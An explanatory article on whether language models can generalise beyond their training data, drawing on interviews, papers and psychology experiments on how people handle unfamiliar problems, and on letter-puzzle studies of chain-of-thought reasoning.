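# Whether language models can generalise and search beyond their training data, compared with people in unfamiliar situations

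## The question, and what counts as outside the training distribution

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do programs that write software or attempt mathematical proofs. Developers build a model by fitting it to an enormous collection of existing text, but eventually someone gives it a problem unlike anything in that collection. People often meet unfamiliar problems too, such as when they start a new job or play a board game for the first time. They rely partly on what they already know, but they also notice what they are missing, ask about it, try things out, and compare possible answers before choosing one. Researchers disagree about how much of this a language model can do, and about whether its abilities come from the basic training on text or from the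 further training and surrounding software that developers add.

### How a language model learns

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Write the tokens of a text as $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and the model's adjustable numbers, its weights, as $\theta$. At every position $t$ the model computes $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability of the actual token given all the tokens before it. Training changes the weights so as to lower the loss, which for one text is

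$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and which developers average over all the training texts. With logarithms to base 2 the loss counts bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and a token to which it gave one hundredth costs about 6.6. This procedure is next-token prediction. To produce text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the step.

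The texts come from a training distribution, the process of writing, publishing and filtering that determines which texts turn up and how often. The loss constrains the model only on texts that this process could produce. Two models with the same average loss can behave quite differently on texts to which the distribution gives no probability, and the loss provides no basis for choosing between them. Any sensible behaviour on those texts has to come from the way a model's design and training carry over regularities from texts the distribution does cover.

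Such a model may still learn more than surface patterns, as Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who built one of the first general-purpose language models, explains in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, a February 2026 interview with Tim Scarfe. To predict the name that follows a remark about a veto by the US president of 1956, a model needs some record of who held the office, and it helps to represent presidents, leaders and groups of people in general. Howard trained his model, ULMFiT, to predict the next word of Wikipedia overnight on a single gaming processor, then trained it for about an hour on film reviews. After a few more minutes of tuning, it beat specialised systems at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

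Developers now call the first, general stage of training pre-training and most of what follows post-training. Post-training usually includes more next-token prediction, on examples of instructions with good replies, and often includes reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the usual reinforcement learning procedure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in the episode *Ilya Sutskever*. The model receives a problem and takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution, a grader scores the solution, and that score is used as the training signal for every step. Training makes the steps from high-scoring attempts more probable.

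In-context learning, by contrast, changes the model's behaviour through its input and leaves the weights alone. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, give the example of the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model answers 12, following the rule of adding the two numbers and then adding one. They take this to refute the view that models merely emit the likeliest next token, because they think the likeliest token after "8 + 3 =" is 11. That inference seems too quick, because models are trained to predict each token from everything before it, and after two sums of this kind the likeliest continuation may well be 12. The example does show that a text can set up a new task, and that a model has to perform the task to predict such texts well.

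### Four kinds of novelty

Out-of-distribution generalisation means correct performance on inputs that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. This definition is too broad if it is applied to individual inputs. There are about eight billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so almost any particular sum of two such numbers will be rare or absent in training, even if sums of that kind are common. It makes more sense to ask whether the kind of input is rare. A kind of input can be new in several ways, and there is an example of each in arithmetic.

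- New instances are fresh cases of a familiar kind, such as 48,317 + 20,956 for a model whose training texts contain many five-digit sums but not that one.
- New combinations join parts that training covered separately. A model may have met both addition and Roman numerals without ever meeting a sum like XVII + XXVI. Success here is compositional generalisation.
- Greater length means more steps of the same procedure, as when a model that trained on numbers of up to ten digits has to add numbers of forty.
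- New rules change which answer is correct. In base nine, 7 + 5 makes 13.

Most researchers would regard new instances as ordinary generalisation and reserve "out of distribution" for the other categories. New rules pose a distinct difficulty because training makes the model likely to give the familiar answer. Few real tasks fit only one category. Base-nine sums appear in some textbooks, so they are probably scarce rather than absent in a large model's training data, and a long problem under new rules is new in both its length and its rules.

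### The dispute over the boundary

Geometry appears to offer a way to define in advance which inputs lie outside the training data. Each training example is a point with one coordinate per measured quantity, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The convex hull of the examples is the set of all their weighted averages. On a flat page, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting for a new point inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting for one outside is extrapolation.

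Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this definition helps little. They cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about $N$ points drawn at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a further point almost surely falls outside the hull of the others unless $N$ exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$, which is about eleven trillion for 100 dimensions and more than $10^{27}$ for 200. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given the cause: volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. In a ball of 100 dimensions, over 99 per cent of the volume lies in the outer twentieth of the radius, and no practical sample covers that shell. The same problem arises even if the data lie on a single curve that winds through many dimensions, because the required sample size depends on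 the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve.

Real pictures behave in the same way. Balestriero and his co-authors took the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes for each picture and selected some of them at random. With 10 numbers, between 90 and 95 per cent of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures, depending on the collection. With 30 numbers, the share dropped to 14 per cent for handwritten digits and to 1 per cent or less for two collections of photographs. Since networks of this type classify new pictures very well, they conclude that a point's position relative to the hull does not indicate how well a model will do on it. Applying this result to language models is an inference, because the data were pictures and text consists of discrete symbols. But language models turn text into vectors with hundreds or thousands of coordinates,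 so the same problem probably arises. Distance from the hull might be a more useful measure than whether a point falls inside it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that image classification requires extrapolation even with 64 features, to an extent it describes as "significant yet limited".

Howard uses the same geometry to explain why models fail. He tells Scarfe that a curve fitted to points on a page goes in wild directions beyond the region the points cover, and that a language model does the same in more dimensions. But if nearly every input lies beyond that region, models should fail nearly always, and they do not. Curve-fitting can also extrapolate better than he suggests. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for certain smooth functions of infinitely many variables, an approximation can stay accurate outside the region of the data, with an error that shrinks at a polynomial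 rate. In one dimension, stable extrapolation means giving up the exponential rate available inside the region. The theorem does not establish that language models extrapolate well, because nobody has shown that language tasks have the smoothness it requires, but it does mean that Howard's conclusion does not follow from curve-fitting alone.

His claim can still be true in a looser sense, in which "outside" means something like "unlike anything people have written about". A commenter in *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a March 2026 discussion of the interview on the forum LessWrong, sees a problem with this sense too. If "inside the distribution" includes everything anyone has written and everything one can make by recombining it in arbitrarily abstract ways, it is hard to name anything outside it. After any failure, one can say that the model must have gone outside its distribution,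 but the commenter objects that this explains nothing unless someone can predict the failures in advance.

Howard sorts his own examples into inside and outside the training distribution after seeing the result. Anthropic had Claude write a C compiler in the programming language Rust, and Howard calls this success interpolation because the training data contain both compilers and Rust. When a conversation about his own research suddenly goes wrong, he concludes that the model has left the distribution. He may be right in both cases, but he has independent evidence only for the compiler. According to Howard, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used Clang compiler, found in Claude's code a design choice of Lattner's own that he now regards as a mistake and that no other compiler shares. That suggests copying, at least in that part of the code. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion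 would drop the boundary altogether, arguing that anything except a literal lookup table extrapolates a little and that the useful question is how far.

To meet the commenter's objection, an experimenter has to say before the test what is new about the inputs, and has to have grounds for saying so besides the model's failure. The best ground is knowledge of the full training data, which researchers have when they train a small model themselves. Companies keep much of the data behind commercial models confidential, as Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues note, and test questions sometimes leak into it. For these models, an experimenter can write problems after training has ended or change the rules of a familiar task. The experimenter should also test the model on an equally hard familiar version, because otherwise a low score may only reflect the difficulty of the problems.

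Tayyar Madabushi and his co-authors would add two conditions for crediting a model with applying knowledge to something new. Memory of similar material must be an unlikely explanation, and the prompt must not contain examples that supply the generalisation being tested. The second condition is strict, since teachers routinely show pupils worked examples. But it still matters whether the model or the person who wrote the prompt supplied the generalisation, and a comparison with people should give both sides the same examples.

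### Searching among answers and seeking information

When a program crashes, a programmer can read the code and compare several explanations in her head, or she can run the program again with a different input and watch what happens. Reading and comparing is internal search, because she generates and weighs candidate answers without new information from outside. Running the program again is information-seeking, as is asking a colleague or looking something up. If the cause of the crash is in a file she has not seen, she cannot confirm it by internal search alone.

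Researchers can measure how good a question or an experiment is by its expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits. If eight causes are equally likely, a test that separates four from the other four gains one bit, while a test for a single cause gains about 0.54 bits on average. A system could be excellent at comparing explanations but poor at choosing tests, so a low score on a task that needs both skills doesn't show which one is weak. It is similarly unclear what went wrong in Howard's bad conversations, though the commenter who objected to talk of distributions suspects that the model usually lacks context.

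### The ladder of added machinery

Claims about what "language models" can do often concern quite different systems. The simplest is the bare next-token system, which has had only next-token training. Anything developers build on top of it is added machinery, and these additions can be arranged as a ladder.

1. One bare sample. A program draws one token after another from the bare system, and the first answer counts.
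2. Many samples with selection. A program draws several answers and picks one, by majority vote or with the help of a checker. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, fifty attempts will include a correct one 92 per cent of the time. The user benefits only if something can tell which one it is.
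3. Reinforcement learning. Training on graded attempts changes the weights, so that an answer the model used to produce rarely may become its usual one.
4. Retained context and notes. The harness, meaning the software around the model, decides what the model sees at each step. It can preserve a record of earlier attempts or let the model write notes for later.
5. Tools and outside search programs. The model can run code or query the web, or it can serve as one part of a larger search. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models propose programs, automatic evaluators score them, and the surrounding software builds further attempts on the best ones.

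A system can use a higher rung without using every lower one; for example, developers can give tools to a model that has had no reinforcement learning. The additions also make it harder to judge whether a problem is new to a model. Problems that a model practises during reinforcement learning become part of its training. Sutskever says that, from what he hears, all the companies have teams producing new practice environments, and he suspects that people take inspiration for these from the public evaluations. A test that was new to a model after pre-training may therefore be familiar by the time anyone reports a score.

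Howard and Scarfe disagree about whether critics or verifiers can take a model beyond its training data. Scarfe thinks that models do become creative under these constraints, and gives AlphaEvolve as an example. Howard replies that the type of mathematical model is the obstacle: "it can do it, but it won't do it well". Howard may be talking about the model alone and Scarfe about the whole system. A system can still find something new when nearly all of its model's proposals are poor, provided the evaluator is reliable and the model makes enough attempts.

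Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers, is not a separate rung because it can occur on several of them. Pre-training texts include worked solutions, so a bare system can produce a chain of thought. A prompt can also ask for one, and reinforcement learning can reward chains that end in correct answers. In every case, the program samples the reasoning tokens the same way it samples any others. Writing out the reasoning gives the model more computation before it answers and room to compare candidates, so it can search internally without an outside program. A gain from written reasoning does not show that next-token training fell short unless we also know what taught the model to reason this way.

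### The main positions

A model types perhaps 90 per cent of Howard's code, and he thinks models are good at creativity that combines remembered things. He denies that they cope with anything beyond that, and says that several times a day he sees one turn from very clever to "worse than stupid". He works on new problems for a living, and is describing the models of early 2026. But this is one person's experience, and there is no record of how often the same models succeeded on equally new problems.

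Tayyar Madabushi and his colleagues call their view context-directed extrapolation. Models extrapolate from regularities in their training data, and the prompt directs them to the relevant ones. Howard denies that models extrapolate at all, but both accounts predict failure where the training data contains little relevant material. Some evidence supports the context-directed view. If a prompt contains a random token A followed by a random token B, and A then appears again, models tend to continue with B. According to work that Tayyar Madabushi and his colleagues cite, this ability weakens when the tokens were infrequent in pre-training, even though it looks like a general procedure that doesn't depend on memory. They extend their view to models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, based on 2025 evidence about early examples such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but they don't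 consider agents with tools.

Sutskever's complaint is mainly about learning. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagines two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who does well after 100. Patel agrees that the second student will have the better career, and Sutskever likens models to an extreme version of the first. Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, but not in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone. He infers that people may have "better machine learning", but offers no measurements. Slow learning also doesn't rule out strong performance afterwards, since a model that needed a thousand times as much text as a person might still solve more new problems once trained.

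The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made the broadest claim in 2026, when he argued that people have an ability he calls strong generalisation and that language models lack it. He means the mix of skills that lets people work and plan in novel situations without losing track of what is going on. A person first recognises that a situation does not fit the usual concepts, then finds or invents concepts that do, and finally weighs them to reach a verdict. Armstrong thinks models are already good at the weighing but bad at the earlier steps. He admits that nobody can define the ability precisely. This makes the claim as a whole hard to refute, because he can attribute any success on a benchmark to some simpler pattern, but experimenters can test the separate steps. Armstrong's own research programme, which aims to extend human values to new situations, does not depend on the claim. He argues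 in *Value generalisation theory of change* that the work becomes more urgent if models develop the ability without help.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion doubts an assumption behind all of these comparisons, that people do well in unfamiliar situations. The participant argues that people also do poorly outside their own experience, and that this is less obvious only because their experiences differ so much. Often a problem stays open for years and then three groups solve it almost at once. If the solution combines five ideas, the problem is nearly impossible until other people have published three of them, still very hard at that point, and much easier once they have published four. This is a good reason not to compare models with an imaginary person who creates from nothing. It does not show that models are as capable as people, because people also come up with the missing ideas,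 and the same participant judges current models clearly weaker at that.

It may not be possible to compare language models and people on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes both within one domain. Such a model might be better than most adults at combining familiar parts in new ways but do worse than a child when the rules of a game change.

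## What people do in an unfamiliar situation

Armstrong's three steps begin with recognising that a situation does not fit the usual concepts and end with reaching a verdict. They resemble an older account of how people handle confusing events, a process that *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) calls sensemaking. According to that paper, people always start from some viewpoint, however minimal, called a frame. The frame explains the facts at hand and guides the search for more. Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, a short statement of the model, describes how people both fit data into a frame and fit a frame around the data.

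Suppose a woman is staying in a friend's flat while he is away. The shower starts hot and turns cold after a couple of minutes. She has a hot-water tank at home, so she assumes that this flat has one too and that it has run out. This assumption is her frame, and it guides what she looks into, such as the tank's size and how long it takes to refill. She waits two hours and tries again, and the water turns cold just as quickly. She can now elaborate the frame (perhaps the tank is tiny), question it, or replace it.

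A participant in Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, a forum discussion of the model, says that experts and novices construct, question, elaborate and replace frames in exactly the same ways. If so, experts do better mainly because they start with better frames. A plumber, for example, would probably have considered the type of boiler straight away.

### Noticing that something does not fit

The second cold shower matters only if the woman sees it as a gap in her explanation. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people perceive a gap in their knowledge or understanding. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) restated this as a gap between what people know and what they want to know, and described information as rewarding apart from any use it has.

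In this theory, curiosity depends on existing knowledge, because a person has to know something about a subject to see what is missing. Consistent with this, Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* reports that curiosity peaked when people had a good guess about an answer but were not quite sure of it. The theory also implies that people will not be curious about a gap they cannot see. If the woman were satisfied with the idea of a tiny tank, she would take short showers for a week and never wonder about it.

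People sometimes choose not to fill gaps in their knowledge even when they notice them. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) also describe a motive they call motivated attention, the wish to dwell on good news and ignore bad. If the woman suspected she had broken the boiler, she might prefer not to investigate.

Neither theory explains much about how the noticing happens. In the sensemaking model, people question a frame when the facts clash with it enough, but the model has no measure of "enough", so it is hard to predict when a particular person will start to doubt.

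### Finding the features that matter

On the third day the woman fills the kitchen sink and the water stays hot for ten minutes, too long for a tiny tank. She remembers a holiday cottage with a boiler that heated water as it flowed and switched itself off when the flow was too weak, and she realises that she has been turning the shower down once she is in it. She could have observed the strength of the flow from the first day, but it did not seem relevant while she was thinking about tanks.

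People often fail to connect knowledge they already have with the problem in front of them, as Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak found in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays, when rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads to it would explode under a large force, so he sent small groups down many roads at once.

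Without the story, about 10 per cent of students thought of converging rays. With it, about 30 per cent did, rising to about 75 per cent once the experimenters hinted that the story might help. The exact rates varied between experiments, but the hint made a large difference. Nearly half the students could apply the general's method to the tumour but did so only after the hint.

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak tried to close this gap. Asking students to summarise the story, or adding a diagram or a statement of the general principle, did little good. Students did better when they compared two stories with the same solution. Many then worked out the general idea of convergence for themselves, and the better they expressed it, the more likely they were to solve the tumour problem. So people can extract an abstract pattern from very few examples, but they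 may need someone to give them the right examples to compare.

### Forming a rough account

The woman now has a theory of the boiler, though she could not say how it detects the flow or where it switches off. Her theory only has to be good enough to predict what the shower will do next. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), a preprint of work that *Nature* published in July 2026, Collins, Zhang and colleagues studied how rough such first theories are. They designed 121 two-player games in which players place pieces on a grid, as in noughts and crosses. The games differed in the size and shape of the board, how many pieces a player could place per turn, and what ended the game. In some, a player who completed a line lost.

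More than 1,000 people took part, in separate groups. One group of 238 read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely a draw was and how often the first player would win. Another 246 judged how much fun the games would be. Another 302 played one another, one round per game, and 314 more watched recordings of these matches and predicted the next move.

The team compared the results with a computer model, the Intuitive Gamer, which looks only one move ahead. For each legal move $a$ it computes a value $V(a)$, which is higher the more the move advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move at random with probability

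$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{V(b)}}$$

so that better moves are more likely but not certain. To judge a game before anyone has played it, the model plays about six imaginary games against itself and looks at how they end.

This simple procedure, the Intuitive Gamer, accounted for 81 per cent of the variation between games in people's average estimates of who would win. That is about as much as any model could achieve, because the averages from one half of the participants accounted for only 82 per cent of the variation in the other half's. A version that looked about five moves ahead and evaluated positions more expertly accounted for 65 per cent, and one that moved at random accounted for 47 per cent. Collins and colleagues also found that the Intuitive Gamer explained people's moves in actual matches better than either alternative in 37 of 41 games. It did less well in noughts and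 crosses, which people already knew, and in some of the games where completing a line loses.

People's quick judgements were also fairly accurate. For the 78 games whose result under perfect play the team could estimate, that result accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in people's estimates. The Intuitive Gamer uses about 500 times fewer board evaluations than the expert version to reach its judgements, so a beginner can form a reasonable first impression with very little computation. Its simulations also predicted which games people expected to enjoy, which suggests that similar rough simulations help people decide whether a problem is worth their time.

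A close fit to averages does not prove that each person plays six games in their head, and the team calls for finer studies of individuals. More importantly, the researchers built into the model the ideas that lines matter and that players should block each other. The study therefore skips the step where Gick and Holyoak's students got stuck. The players knew this kind of game and could tell from the rules which features to attend to.

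### Testing and revising

To check her theory, the woman runs the shower at full strength for ten minutes, and the water stays hot. When she turns the shower down, the water goes cold. Changing only the flow lets her separate its effect from the effect of time. She couldn't do this before because she had always turned the shower down at about the same time after getting in.

Children can do something similar before they start school. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, showed 60 preschoolers, averaging about four and a half years old, a machine that lit up and played music when certain plastic beads were on it. Some children saw all four training beads work, and the others saw only two of the four work. The experimenter then brought out two new pairs of beads, one that snapped apart and one that was glued together. Each pair set off the machine, and the experimenter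 left the child to play for a minute.

Expected information gain shows what there was to learn. If $H$ is the uncertainty about the hypotheses $h$, in bits, the gain from an action $A$ with possible results $d$ is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(A) = H(h) - \sum_d P(d \mid A)\, H(h \mid d, A)$$

Suppose that a child who saw half the training beads work gives each new bead an even chance of working. Once a pair has set off the machine, it is equally likely that only the left bead works, only the right one works, or both work. The child's uncertainty is then $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. Putting the pair back on the machine gives no information, because the machine will light up in all three cases. Testing one bead alone gives 0.92 bits on average, and testing each bead separately gives all 1.58. A child who saw every training bead work has almost nothing left to learn about the pair.

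Of the 20 children who had seen every bead work, one pulled the pair apart and tested both beads. In the two groups of 20 who had seen only half of the beads work, 9 and 10 children did so. The variety of play was about the same in every group, so the children in these two groups were not just more active.

Cook and colleagues then gave 40 other children only the glued pair. Nine of the 20 who had reason to be uncertain stood the pair on end so that only one bead touched the machine, then tried the other end. Only one of the other 20 did this. Nobody had shown the children this method, and the researchers had not thought of it until they saw children do it in a pilot study. The groups were small, and more than half of the uncertain children never ran the informative test. The researchers expect the skill to break down easily when a task has more variables or conflicts with what children already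 believe, and they cite studies in which older students struggled to design controlled experiments.

Adults can do badly on a task that looks easy. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would tell them whether each set obeyed the rule. They were to announce the rule once they felt sure. The rule was that the numbers increase, but only 6 of the 29 got it right on their first announcement. Many settled on a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two, and tested it with sets that fit it, like 8, 10, 12.

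Every such set fits both the narrow rule and the true one, so testing it cannot show which is correct. Testing 1, 2, 3 would have distinguished them. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases one expects to succeed is often sensible, but fails here because the true rule is so much broader than the guess. This explains the mistake, but the habit can still mislead people in a new situation, because they usually do not know whether their guess is too narrow.

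People seem to be better at testing and applying ideas they already have in mind than at bringing the right idea to mind. This would explain why preschoolers succeeded where university students failed. The beads made the possible explanations obvious, so the children only had to separate them, while Wason's students had to think of an alternative that nothing had suggested to them. The students with the tumour problem failed at a similar point, since many could use the story once they thought of it.

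### Learning from the world and learning from others

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks experiments with children reveal a difference in kind between children and language models. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish passing on what others know from finding out what is true. They count perception, causal reasoning and theory-building as ways of finding out, because contact with the world can correct them. They argue that language models belong with writing, print and libraries as a new technology for passing on knowledge, because nothing in the models' training is designed to check a claim against the world.

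As evidence, they use a machine like the one with the beads, which responds to certain blocks. Depending on the general principle it follows, the machine may need one block or a combination to set it off. Four-year-olds experimented freely and worked out which blocks mattered. The researchers then described the children's experiments in words to several language models, including ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA, and asked which blocks worked, but the models did not infer the correct principles. Children also did better than the models at choosing an everyday object for an unusual purpose.

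These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the block test did not let them choose any experiments, so it shows that they failed to draw conclusions from someone else's data, not whether they can explore. The argument about training is also too strong in one respect. Much of what people write describes the world accurately, so a model that predicts text well has to learn many truths, as in Howard's example of the US president in 1956. But Gopnik's point is about truths that nobody has found and written down yet.

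Her argument applies best to a model that only predicts the next token. A model that runs code and reads the error message gets an answer from outside its training texts, even if it is acting only on a computer. Yiu and colleagues accept that systems trained by reinforcement learning come closer to seeking truth, though the two algorithms of this kind that they tested were still very limited compared with children. Gopnik still holds the general position, and returns to it in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. According to the Templeton Foundation, she thinks the story of the golem, an artificial creature that escapes its maker's control, is the wrong one for current systems. In the usual version of the stone soup tale, a traveller offers to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply all the real ingredients.

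Children, too, depend heavily on what other people show and tell them. Yiu and colleagues cite evidence that children copy pointless steps in actions they have watched, and tend to believe what people tell them until other evidence directly contradicts it. A child who does this may also run clever experiments. The contrast with models therefore depends less on whether children imitate than on whether they can also check what they were told and go beyond it.

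### Why the situation is less new than it looks

The woman in the flat had never seen this boiler, but most of what she faced was familiar. She had used taps all her life and could feel the water's temperature change. Someone had designed the boiler for ordinary people, so there was probably a simple way to use it. She could also have messaged her friend on the first day, and he would have told her to leave the shower fully on.

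Experience of physical objects helps people even in artificial tasks. MIT News describes a computer model called SSUP that played the same physical puzzle game as people. Its designers gave it knowledge of objects, a way to simulate what objects will do, and a way to update its beliefs quickly after each attempt. It solved the puzzles about as often as people did, and in similar ways. A deep-learning system that played Atari video games well but lacked this knowledge of objects could not apply what it had learned to puzzles outside its training. The result suggests that some of what looks like flexible learning comes from knowledge people already had, though it does not prove that people use exactly the same parts as SSUP.

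The preschoolers also had a head start of this kind. They assumed that a bead has to touch the machine to make it work, which made standing the glued pair on end a sensible test. The assumption was useful even though it was wrong in detail. An experimenter controlled the machine with a hidden switch, and when the switch was on, anything that pressed the platform would set the machine off.

*The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that children hear tone of voice, see gestures and know things about their surroundings while they learn to talk, and that text does not record most of this. A language model has read far more than any person, but it may never have encountered something a child learned by dropping a cup. So a task that is routine for a person can be new to a model, and the reverse.

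### What a fair comparison holds equal

Prior knowledge is therefore the hardest thing to match. A grid game is easier for someone who has played noughts and crosses, just as a published psychology test is easier for a model whose training data describes it. Yiu and her co-authors found that some models cited the team's earlier articles on the block machine as the source of their answers. It helps to test both people and models on newly written problems and on an equally hard familiar version. Experimenters can also ask people what similar tasks they have seen.

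Differences in memory can favour either models or people. A model with the general's story in its prompt can refer to every word while it works on the tumour problem, whereas a student has to recall the story. Over several rounds of a game, people may have the advantage because they remember earlier rounds, while a model does not unless its harness keeps a record. If people may take notes, models should be able to as well.

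People and models also need the same chance to interact. A child who handles the beads can choose each test after seeing the last result, but a model given a finished list of results cannot. Letting the model choose its own tests would fix this, provided it gets no more attempts than the child. The experimenter should also say which rung of the ladder the model is on, because a person with a search engine is not comparable to a person without one.

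Finally, the result of a comparison depends on which people are chosen and how their scores are combined. Six of Wason's 29 students found the rule at the first announcement, so a model that did the same would beat the typical student but only equal the best. The games study averaged estimates over many participants, whose individual errors partly cancel out, so it would be unfair to compare a single answer from a model with that average. It makes sense to report the whole spread of human scores and to choose people whose experience suits the question. That means beginners for a claim about meeting something new, and working specialists for a claim that a model can replace them.

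## Recombining learned steps: when training carries over and when it does not

With a commercial model, an experimenter often has to use material that is probably rare in the training data, such as obscure programming languages. Researchers who write all the training data themselves can list every possible combination of operations, leave one out of training, and test the model on it. "Outside the training distribution" then has an exact meaning, and a program can check every line of the model's working.

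However, these models are usually small and have trained only on the puzzle. Large models train on texts such as recipes, exam solutions and program code, all of which contain instructions to carry out in order. A model trained on a single puzzle may fail simply because it lacks this background.

### A puzzle with letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to apply two main operations to strings of letters. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so rotating twice restores the original string. A shift moves the first letter to the end. Each problem gives a string and two operations. The model writes the result of the first operation, then the remaining operation, then the answer.

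Take the word FROG, and suppose that the training data contains three of the four possible pairs of operations, each applied to many strings.

| Operations | After the first | Answer | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, shift | SEBT | EBTS | Yes |
| Shift, rotate | ROGF | EBTS | Yes |
| Shift, shift | ROGF | OGFR | Yes |
| Rotate, rotate | SEBT | FROG | No |

Rotation comes first in one of the trained pairs and second in another, so rotating twice only combines familiar steps. The models got the whole output right every time on trained pairs, but only 0.01 per cent of the time on the missing pair. They always wrote the first step correctly, so the errors were in the final answer. Zhao and colleagues think the models copied the most similar pair from training. Given FROG, for example, a model would correctly write SEBT, then shift it instead of rotating it and answer EBTS.

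Models that had trained on only one pair did no better on new pairs, with one exception. After training only on rotate-then-shift, they got every answer right for shift-then-rotate, but every written first step was wrong. As the table shows, both pairs end in EBTS, so a model can follow the wrong order and still reach the right answer. When the team replaced rotation with reversing the string, so that the order of the operations mattered, the models got nothing right. Scoring only the answers in the first test would have suggested an ability the models did not have.

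Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no answers right for strings of two, three, five or six letters. In one example, the model gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem. Accuracy on new lengths improved when the team grouped and cut the training text so that it covered a range of lengths.

Zhao and colleagues also tested changes in format by inserting meaningless tokens into familiar problems, or by deleting or replacing existing tokens. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more of the problem. But some of these edits affected more than the format. In one example, deleting one of the two operations also changed the number of steps and the correct answer.

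A theorem accompanies the experiments. Let $\Delta$ be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Let $B$ be the largest possible loss and $n$ the number of training examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

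where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test problems and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ the average loss on the training examples. This is an upper limit on the test loss, so it can guarantee that a model will do well but cannot show that it will do badly. If every test problem uses a pair that training left out, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, twice the largest loss that can occur. The case for a "brittle mirage", as Zhao and colleagues call chain of thought outside the training distribution, therefore rests on the experiments alone.

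### What a few more examples repaired

The failures were easy to repair with further training. The models generally learned a missing combination quickly when it made up about 15 in every 100,000 training examples. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges what the model covers, and warn against relying on it for every new failure.

The warning is reasonable, but the speed of the repair also suggests that the models had learned something reusable. The few added examples can have covered only a small part of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, so the models must have applied the new combination to the rest without seeing it done. They apparently had the operations already and needed only a few examples to use them in the new order. The repair worked less well for new arrangements of letters. It was still quick when the added examples closely resembled the test strings,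 but limited when they differed from them by three edits.

### Whether the puzzle represents larger models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that these experiments support broad conclusions. He was responding to results from a model with about 600,000 weights, which he thinks is too small to break a procedure into its parts. He does not expect the results to carry over to models with billions of weights.

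In the current version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues also trained larger models from scratch, with up to three billion weights, and the failures remained. They also fine-tuned (trained further) two existing language models on the letter puzzles: LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with about 8 and 14 billion weights. Both solved the trained combinations perfectly. On the missing combination, LLaMA got 8.5 per cent right and Qwen 0.01 per cent. With three operations instead of two, LLaMA got none right and Qwen 0.26 per cent, and both also failed with only one. A 5 per cent disturbance to the format cut LLaMA's accuracy to 32 per cent and Qwen's to 10 per cent.

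So model size alone does not explain the failure. Narrow training data still could, because a model trained only on letter strings has learned only about letter strings, even if it has three billion weights. Fine-tuning a large model on a single puzzle may also make it less flexible on that puzzle. Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the two language models do when given a plain explanation of the operations instead of fine-tuning.

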